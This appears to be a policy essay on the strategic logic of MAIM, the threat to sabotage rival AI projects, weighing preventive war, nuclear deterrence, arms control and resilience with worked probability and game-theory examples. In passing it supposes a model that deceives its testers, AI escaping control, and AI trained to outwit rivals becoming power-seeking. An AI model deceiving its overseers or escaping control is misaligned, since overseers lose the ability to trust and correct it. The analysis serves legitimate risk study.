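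The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), imagined a man who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who is also armed. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the man may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may be about to shoot only because he expects the man to.

A small example shows how much this reasoning can add to the danger. Suppose each of two states has a 5 percent chance of attacking because of a false alarm, and otherwise attacks only if that seems better than waiting. A state that waits loses 60 if its rival attacks. A state that attacks avoids this loss but suffers a different one, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Its rival does not know the size of that loss.

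If each state thinks the other will attack with probability p, waiting costs it 60p on average. It therefore attacks if its own cost is below 60p, which happens with probability 0.6p. Since both reason in this way,

p = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6p

which gives p = 0.116. Mutual fear has more than doubled each state's chance of attacking, from 5 to about 12 percent. If waiting for the rival to attack cost 90 instead of 60, the chance would be 34 percent.

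The second number matters because MAIM deliberately leaves AI projects exposed. But a nuclear-armed state that lost every data center could still destroy its attacker's cities, so it has less reason to strike first than a state that might lose its missiles. Schelling's problem would become much worse if AI threatened the nuclear weapons themselves.

### Whether AI would undo nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that advanced AI could reveal the position of every nuclear submarine or produce a missile shield that works. Fearon thinks neither is likely. Schelling observed that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To remove that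 security, AI would have to give its owner either the ability to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike or a nearly perfect defense against them.

A disarming first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. If the enemy has 100 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the attacker destroys them all only 37 percent of the time. Even at 99.9 percent per weapon, at least one survives about one time in ten. Fearon adds that nobody could test such a plan in advance, and that the enemy could make the strike harder with decoys.

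A cyberattack might disable many weapons at once, so each weapon's chance of surviving would no longer be independent of the others'. But Fearon assumes that nuclear systems are already largely disconnected from outside networks, and expects governments to isolate them further if the threat grows. An attack on an enemy's communications would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

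A missile shield would not stop every nuclear attack. A state could use missiles that change course unpredictably, release underwater drones near a port, or smuggle in small nuclear devices as traffickers do with drugs. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defenses.

Fearon concludes that getting AGI first is unlikely to bring the kind of sudden military advantage that would justify a preemptive attack. If governments agreed, they would have much less reason to fear a rival's success. They could still fear that the rival would lose control of its AI. Fearon takes no position on AI systems that themselves threaten security, and nuclear weapons offer little protection against an AI that has escaped control.

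Rendall and colleagues think Fearon dismisses superintelligence too easily. He doubts it is worth trying to define something nobody can currently conceive of, and they reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do. As Fearon points out, if AI might do anything physics allows, one can imagine endless threats, with no way to protect against them.

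Fearon and Rendall et al. agree more closely about the dangers of a crisis. Fearon considers a planned nuclear first strike unlikely and worries more about two states each fearing that the other will strike first during an intense crisis or at the start of a war. Rendall et al. likewise argue that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire.

### How likely preventive war is

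Researchers disagree widely about the chance of a preventive war over AI. Burdette and Demelash (2025) are among the least worried. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they develop a framework of variables that affect the risk, use three scenarios to consider how such a war might start, and judge the probability to be low in absolute terms.

They also found that a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One reason may be that a state with AGI would have seen what AGI could do and might have new weapons to fight with. A state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast and attack a rival that was ahead of it. The finding partly supports MAIM, because a threat that kept every state from gaining a monopoly would also prevent a war to preserve one.

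A retitled version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers the pressures for preventive military action, which could be as limited as a single airstrike. According to the newsletter Import AI, the study concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter argues that this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how much AI could change the world may help leaders prepare but may also give them a reason to attack.

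*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) finds a similar problem in the case for racing. A government might race because it believes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If its rivals believe this too, and care above all about their own survival, they have a strong reason to fight before they lose the race. If superintelligence would not be decisive, governments have less reason to fight, but also less reason to race.

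How long the advantage would last also matters. Delaney suggests that China might not attack if it expected to catch up quickly, perhaps by stealing American models. But China has less computing power than the United States, so it might fall behind even with the same models.

So far, governments have had little evidence of a coming intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a preventive war but also less likely to guard against rogue AI. They expect the risk of war to be greatest if it became evident that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed falls far short of showing such rapid self-improvement, but evidence of this kind could change officials' minds.

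Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that appears harmless. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. The crisis also shows that leaders may look for an alternative to attacking, since President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the airstrikes some of his advisers wanted.

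Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Delaney adds that sabotage of AI facilities on American soil would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan.

### What players recommended in a simulated crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which such beliefs affected people's advice. Participants played officials advising the American president, in a meeting led by a simulated national security advisor. They first read intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American AI company asked for government support after crossing a threshold that it said amounted to AGI.

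RAND ran the exercise six times. Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which the government could have carried out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or counter China's, while those who gave more weight to safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

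The exercise helps trace how advisers get from a belief about AI to a recommendation. It can't show how often a real government would choose force, because all six groups reacted to the same script and only advised an imaginary president. They also played only the American side, so no Chinese team could misread their recommendations. Swaine's simulation included a Chinese team and revealed a misunderstanding that the Americans had not expected. Players in both exercises knew that nobody would die if they were wrong.

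### China's first nuclear bomb

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, when China was close to building a bomb. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson have reconstructed the debate from declassified records. President Kennedy considered a Chinese bomb a grave danger. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested. That September, Kennedy and Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, discussed whether commandos could reach China's nuclear plants by air. The Pentagon also studied airstrikes.

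A State Department study argued against attacking China's nuclear program. Robert Johnson, who wrote it, thought that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much and that China would use it cautiously. An attack could miss plants that American intelligence had not found, and would at best delay the program by a few years. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, though they were willing to reconsider if war with China broke out for other reasons. China tested its first bomb on October 16.

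American intelligence was wrong about both the timing of the test and the type of bomb. In August, analysts had judged that the test would probably not happen before the end of the year. They had also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium. A government planning an attack would have had the wrong date and an incomplete idea of which plants mattered.

The United States held back from attacking China's nuclear program even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, which supports Burdette and Demelash's view that preventive war is unlikely. Such an attack would have been less dangerous than one on China or the United States today. In 1969, after border clashes with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never carried one out. Israel and the United States did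 attack nuclear programs in Iraq and Iran, but neither Iraq nor Iran had a bomb.

President Johnson's decision not to attack China's nuclear program is weaker evidence of how leaders would respond to a rival's AI project if they expect superintelligence to be decisive. Johnson's advisers could accept a Chinese bomb because the United States would keep a far larger arsenal. They might have decided differently if they had expected the first test to leave the United States at China's mercy. They also had no equivalent of a cyberattack, which a president today might approve as a step well short of war.

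### Delaney's estimate

Delaney divides the path to MAIM into three steps and estimates the chance of each. The first, at 70 percent, is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. If China does expect this, Delaney estimates a 60 percent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

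0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252

So Delaney gives MAIM about a 25 percent chance of slowing AI in this way. The same figures also imply the chances of the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China attacks and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
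| China attacks and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

In other words, for every three cases in which the attacks make the United States back down, there are two in which they don't.

The 17 percent covers cases in which the United States refuses to back down, which might not lead to war. The United States might simply continue its work in underground data centers, or it might sabotage Chinese projects in return. If one in ten of these cases led to nuclear war, the overall chance of nuclear war would be about 1.7 percent, and if one in three did, it would be 5.6 percent. Delaney doesn't estimate what fraction would lead to nuclear war. The 25 percent might also include cases in which the two countries fight for a while before the United States gives in.

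Delaney's 42 percent chance of serious attacks can be reconciled with Burdette and Demelash's low probability of war. Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage, such as hiring American criminals to cut cables, and considers these far more likely than missile strikes. It is unclear whether such methods would delay all American AI development by six months. Saboteurs might have to hit several companies repeatedly, which would also make the attacks harder to keep secret.

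Delaney gives reasons on both sides for the final step. The American public probably cares more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China, and China might offer to slow its own AI work in exchange. But American leaders might see concessions as weakness. They might also think China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" and then done little.

The estimates also depend on one another, as Delaney acknowledges, because China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. Suppose a tougher American policy cut the chance that the United States would back down after an attack from 60 to 30 percent, and the chance of an attack from 60 to 40 percent. The overall chance of an attack would fall from 42 to 28 percent, but the chance of an attack that did not make the United States back down would rise from about 17 to 20 percent.

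The table does not separately list the outcome MAIM's supporters most hope for, in which the threat works and nobody attacks. Delaney notes that if the United States expected China to attack and itself to back down, its best choice might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. That outcome would fall within the 28 percent, so the 25 percent figure may understate how often MAIM would slow AI.

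### Whether MAIM adds to the danger

Hendrycks and Khoja are largely right that the race creates a danger of war with or without MAIM. A state could attack because it feared domination or thought it would soon be too late to act, even if nobody had announced a policy of sabotage.

Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, would also accept threats of force in extreme cases, but wants a coalition of states to make them in defense of well-defined safety standards. Brundage contrasts this with a preemptive strike, which becomes more likely without such standards. MAIM is currently closer to the situation without standards, because states have not agreed on what would count as crossing its red lines.

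A public threat also leaves a government with fewer choices. In 1964, Johnson could let China's first nuclear test go ahead because the United States had never promised to prevent it. If Kennedy had publicly threatened to use force to stop the test, Johnson would have had to attack China or show the Soviet Union that the United States did not carry out its threats.

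## Whether the threat lowers total risk

Threatening to sabotage AI projects lowers total risk if it prevents more expected harm from AI than it adds from war:

fall in the chance of an AI catastrophe × harm of the catastrophe > rise in the chance of war × harm of the war

An AI race could lead to war even if nobody threatened sabotage, so only the rise in the chance of war counts against the threat. The threat also can't remove more danger than the race poses. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent should not accept a 2-percentage-point rise in the chance of an equally harmful war, however well the threat works.

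### How much war risk sabotage could justify

In the two-state illustration with a shared loss, A and B carry out a total of about 9.5 units of sabotage, which cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 5 to 1.5 percent. If a war would be as bad as the catastrophe, the sabotage is worthwhile only if it adds less than 3.5 percentage points to the chance of war. The break-even figure is about 0.37 percentage points per unit, or one war for every 270 units. If the states ignore the shared loss, 8 units of sabotage cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 2 percent, so the break-even figure is 1 percentage point per unit.

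| Harm of a war compared with an AI catastrophe | Break-even chance of war per unit, if states count the danger | Break-even chance of war per unit, if states ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as bad | 0.19% | 0.5% |
| Equally bad | 0.37% | 1% |
| Half as bad | 0.74% | 2% |
| A tenth as bad | 3.7% | 10% |

Someone who expects an AI catastrophe to kill everyone and a nuclear war to kill a tenth of humanity might use the last row. They might accept an even higher risk of war, since the survivors could rebuild.

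Sabotage achieves less when states already restrain themselves, mainly because there is less danger to remove. It also weakens their restraint, raising each state's racing effort from 12.5 to 21.3 units. If effort had stayed at 12.5, the same sabotage would have cut the risk to about 0.9 percent instead of 1.5 percent.

Individual units also differ widely from the average. With effort fixed at 12.5, the first unit on each side halves the risk from 5 to 2.5 percent, which would justify a 1.25 percent chance of war per unit. The fourth unit on each side would justify only a tenth of that. The states buy the later units mostly to win. By the time they stop, another unit is worth 5 to the state buying it. About 4.4 of that comes from better odds of winning and 0.6 from greater safety, so a state that cared only about safety would stop much sooner.

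Nobody can estimate the chance of war to a fraction of a percent, but it clearly depends on the kind of attack. Delaney notes that cyberattacks between rivals are already normal, while missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would break with accepted conduct. The risk of war from spoiling a training run might therefore fall below the break-even figure, while the risk from a missile strike on the American or Chinese mainland probably would not. But milder attacks may also achieve less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that even states at war have rarely managed to do severe, targeted damage by cyberattack.

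A single bad crisis could outweigh the benefits of sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* cites President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If a crisis caused by sabotage carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, and such a war were as harmful as an AI catastrophe, a 3.5-percentage-point fall in the risk of AI catastrophe would justify at most about a one-in-ten chance of causing the crisis.

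### How often the threat has to work

The states in the illustration sabotage each other, whereas MAIM's supporters hope the threat alone will be enough. Suppose, with new invented numbers, that an unchecked race carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If the threat works, the rival slows down and the chance falls to 4 percent. If it fails, the state that made it attacks, which reduces the chance of catastrophe to 12 percent but starts a war 15 percent of the time.

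If the threat works 60 percent of the time, the chances of catastrophe and war add up to about 13 percent, compared with 20 percent for the unchecked race. If it works only 20 percent of the time, they add up to about 22 percent. If war and catastrophe are equally harmful, the threat lowers total risk only if it works more than about 30 percent of the time.

That calculation assumes that an unchecked race would never cause a war. If the race carried a 5 percent chance of war, and the threat replaced that risk with its own, the threat would have to work only about 9 percent of the time. The result therefore depends heavily on Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the race is already dangerous without MAIM. Katzke and Futerman offer some support for this claim, citing a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly attacked the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree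 that both racing and deterrence could lead to nuclear war, but say they cannot tell which is more likely to do so.

### Secrecy and weak security

Threats of sabotage also change how openly developers work. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks and for rivals to cooperate on safety. Mazarr thinks threats would make this worse. (The wording is ChatGPT's, in a summary of his plan that Mazarr quotes with approval.)

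The threat of sabotage could make safety findings especially sensitive. If a company found that its newest model had deceived its testers, publishing the finding would help other developers look for the same fault, but it would also give a foreign government evidence that the project was getting out of control. A government that feared sabotage might tell the company to keep quiet, and other developers could then repeat the mistake.

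MAIM also gives governments a reason to leave AI projects less secure than they could be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of cybersecurity whose top level can withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state, and they put AI companies at level two or three. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should not want companies to reach level five, because rivals could then not watch a project or disable it quietly, and might resort to missiles. Stopping short of level five would leave a project vulnerable mainly to the most capable states. But a weakness that let China watch an American project might also let Russia steal the model.

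Katzke and Futerman think a racing state's rivals will keep up with it if they can steal its work, and will have more reason to attack it if they can't. Tight security might also require the state to concentrate its work in a few places, which would make one attack more damaging. Under MAIM, states accept more theft in exchange for a lower risk of attack. This suits a state that mainly fears war better than one that mainly fears the spread of dangerous models.

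### Time gained and what happens afterward

The main benefit missing from the sum is more time to study AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if a race doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. A threat that slowed the race would give them longer. It would also make warnings about a dangerous model more useful, since they are of little use if competition prevents the developer from stopping.

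Supporters of racing reply that a slowdown could also delay safety research, because researchers need advanced AI systems to study and may need them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that this may be true of technical research, but laws and international agreements take months or years to develop, whatever the state of the technology. A threat that slowed AI development might therefore help political efforts more than technical research, but only if governments used the extra time.

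The delay would probably not last. Chips and algorithms would keep improving while states held back their largest projects, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that developers would eventually be able to go beyond today's AI without huge data centers. If these improvements cut the cost of training to a third every year, a developer could buy 27 times as much training for the same money after a three-year standoff. If the standoff then broke down, AI might make several years' worth of progress in one jump, with less chance to learn from the stages in between.

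A standoff might also affect the kind of AI that states build. To keep a rival in check, a state would want systems that could outwit a powerful opponent, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that training AI to do this would encourage it to seek power. They add that states would train AI to serve their own interests even without a standoff, so it is unclear how much difference the standoff would make.

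### Deterrence compared with an unchecked race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also co-wrote the paper by Rendall and colleagues, firmly oppose racing but reach no conclusion about deterrence. They think states should consider deterrence most seriously if there were strong evidence that an AI catastrophe or a rival's dominance was close, and if nobody had a good way to limit the danger. But the same evidence would make states more willing to go to war.

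Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect the milder forms of sabotage to stop working. A large project could use many AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in its own software, and better surveillance could expose saboteurs on site. If missiles were the only option left, a government might have to choose between abandoning its threat and bombing a data center based on uncertain intelligence.

The threat also works only if the people running a project believe it before they do what would trigger it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a nuclear-age saying that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. As chips and algorithms improve, smaller projects would become dangerous, so states would have to keep extending their threats to new targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think escalation would eventually be quite likely if states never replaced the threats with something more stable.

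Deterrence therefore looks better as a way to gain a few years than as a permanent arrangement. Delaney also doubts that a standoff would last without verification, because a state that suspects its rival of cheating is under pressure to cheat first.

### When threats help an agreement

Whether threats would help states to agree on limits depends on why they are racing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated pace. The first to develop AGI gains W, and the other gains a smaller amount, L. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost c from the added danger. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. Against a careful rival, it pays to accelerate if

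(½ − x)(W − L) > c

Suppose W is 100, L is 20 and x is 30 percent, so the left side is 16. If c is 10, a country facing a careful rival expects 66 from accelerating and 60 from staying careful. Both therefore accelerate and expect 50 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither did.

If c is 30, accelerating against a careful rival is worth only 46, so neither country wants to accelerate if it trusts the other to hold back. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same, because it then gets 30 instead of 14. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

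The model does not include sabotage, but a threat of it could help in the prisoner's dilemma. If the threat reduced the expected payoff from accelerating by more than 6, neither country would want to accelerate first, even with c at 10. In the coordination game, the countries already have enough reason to hold back and mainly need to trust each other, so a threat could easily do harm.

Katzke and Futerman believe that the race to superintelligence is a problem of trust. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too.

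Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs for the same outcomes are 5, 1, 3 and 0, which raises the required chance to 33 percent. They warn that only the order of their numbers matters, but the difference still shows how much the case for restraint depends on the gains from cooperation. Before they add those gains, they value mutual restraint at 3, the same as racing alone, and a state would then have to be certain that its rival would also hold back.

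A threat of sabotage can make restraint less risky while making trust harder to build. Suppose that the threat takes half a point off the payoff from racing in the second example. A state would then hold back if it saw at least a 17 percent chance that its rival would too, instead of 33 percent. But if the preparations for sabotage lowered its estimate of that chance from 40 to 10 percent, it would race when it would otherwise have held back.

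Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They also doubt that the American government has consistently raced, since it has allowed some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China. If they are right, a threat meant to stop China from racing could convince it that a race has begun.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that deterrence and cooperation could strengthen each other, because deterrence provides time and cooperation makes better use of it. Suppose that a threat extends the time available for safety work from two years to three, and that cooperation doubles how much researchers achieve each year. Together they would raise the total from two years' worth of work to six. Cooperation alone would yield four, so a threat that ended cooperation would be worse than no threat, because it would yield only three.

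CNAS (2026) recommends both talks and planning for intervention. The two are easier to combine if the talks come first and any penalty enforces a rule that both sides have accepted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions as one possible penalty. They think agreed enforcement would probably not raise the risk of war, but are unsure whether threats like MAIM's would.

### Verified limits

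An agreement that might fail can still reduce risk as much as sabotage does. In the two-state illustration, agreeing to race very slowly would remove nearly all of the 5 percent risk. If a failed agreement left the states no worse off, an agreement with a 70 percent chance of holding would reduce the risk as much as the sabotage does. If each unit of sabotage also carried a 0.1 percent chance of an equally harmful war, an agreement with just over a 50 percent chance of holding would do as well.

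Katzke and Futerman give another example of how an imperfect agreement could change a government's choice. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers equally bad. It therefore goes ahead. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10 percent would give the United States reason to wait, even though China might still cheat.

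The usual obstacle to arms control is that inspections reveal too much, as in the talks on banning nuclear tests. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who consider this the main reason that arms control is rare. Arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell the forbidden technology from civilian technology and when the rest of the economy doesn't depend on it. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition but think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centers that states could keep apart from military computers.

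That seems too optimistic, since a commercial company like Anthropic can speed up its research without outsiders noticing much. Katzke and Futerman admit that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make advanced AI possible on widely available hardware in the long run, and some contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. Verified limits may therefore be temporary too, although an agreement is less likely to lead to war than a threat to bomb.

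Katzke and Futerman doubt that an agreement would need the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed. They think leaders who understood the race's dangers might hold back simply because they expected it to lead to conflict. This is close to MAIM without the announced threat. It leaves governments free to choose their response if a rival cheats, but gives them no agreed plan.

Waiting makes agreement harder. In another version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, AGI may arrive in any round, and careful development can bring steadier benefits in the meantime. With the figures above and c at 10, careful development has to be worth about 0.7 more per round than acceleration if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and 6 more if the chance is 50 percent. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI may replace the best human researchers in 2027, negotiation may soon get harder.

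Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries assess the risks in the same way, and that acceleration by one country creates all the danger. If acceleration by the second country added more, restraint would be more attractive even against a rival that raced. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the model by Roussel and colleagues from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, leaves open whether the conditions for a self-interested pause exist today.

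Rendall and colleagues think the United States and China might still cooperate on safety research if formal limits prove impossible. Whoever finished first would then be more likely to know how to control the resulting AI, though the cooperation would not slow the race.

### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr's plan and Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy would reduce the danger of war by making attacks less useful. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive strategy.

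Adding up the risks of catastrophe and war leaves out a benefit of resilience. Mazarr expects most trouble to come from a series of smaller dangers, such as a criminal using AI to make a pathogen or attack a power grid. Threatening to disable a Chinese data center would do nothing about those dangers, while better cybersecurity and disaster planning would limit the damage no matter who caused it. These measures would also be useful if the forecasts of superintelligence turned out to be wrong.

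Resilience measures would do much less against an AI that could defeat every defense. In the two-state illustration, if the harms are equal, resilience is therefore the better policy only if sabotage would add more than 3.5 percentage points to the risk of war. Mazarr's promise of restraint also has a drawback, because keeping it would mean letting a rival continue a plainly reckless project.

### Which beliefs favor which policy

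Delaney compares MAIM with an American race by asking how likely alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) is to succeed under each, and how good the resulting future would be. Suppose alignment succeeds 90 percent of the time if threats of sabotage slow the race, and 75 percent of the time if the United States races without interference. If nuclear war has a value of zero and a future the two countries share is as good as one the United States dominates, threats are better when the chance that they cause nuclear war is below one in six.

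Other beliefs change the answer:

| Belief | Chance of war at which threats stop being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| A slowdown raises the chance of alignment from 75 to 90 percent | 17% |
| Alignment is fairly easy, and a slowdown raises the chance from 88 to 90 percent | 2% |
| Alignment is hard, and a slowdown raises the chance from 20 to 50 percent | 60% |
| As in the first row, but a shared future is only 80 percent as good as an American one | Threats are never worthwhile |

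The comparison again leaves out any war that the race itself might cause, which would favor threats.

Katzke and Futerman argue that someone who supports racing would need to hold beliefs that are hard to reconcile: that alignment is manageable at high speed, that their own government can be trusted with overwhelming power, and that rivals won't attack. AI that improved fast enough to give one country lasting dominance would also be unusually hard to control. Even if its owners controlled it, a few officials or executives would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals. Someone who wants the United States to win in order to protect democracy should therefore worry that winning could weaken democracy at home.

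Supporters of MAIM must think AI is very dangerous and also have some confidence that governments can recognize a dangerous project in time and disable it without starting a war. Someone who sees the danger but lacks that confidence has more reason to favor verified limits, especially if they think Chinese and American leaders could come to share their fear. If they think leaders will never agree to limits without pressure, they may still favor threats despite the risk.

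Resilience makes the most sense to people who, like Mazarr, expect AI to advance gradually and consider great-power war the more serious danger. They can also accept a fairly high chance of smaller accidents, because resilience helps with those.

Delaney identifies work that is worthwhile on any of these views, including research on alignment and verification methods. Better verification would help states enforce limits and make MAIM safer by reducing attacks on harmless projects. But it would also give states less need to threaten sabotage.
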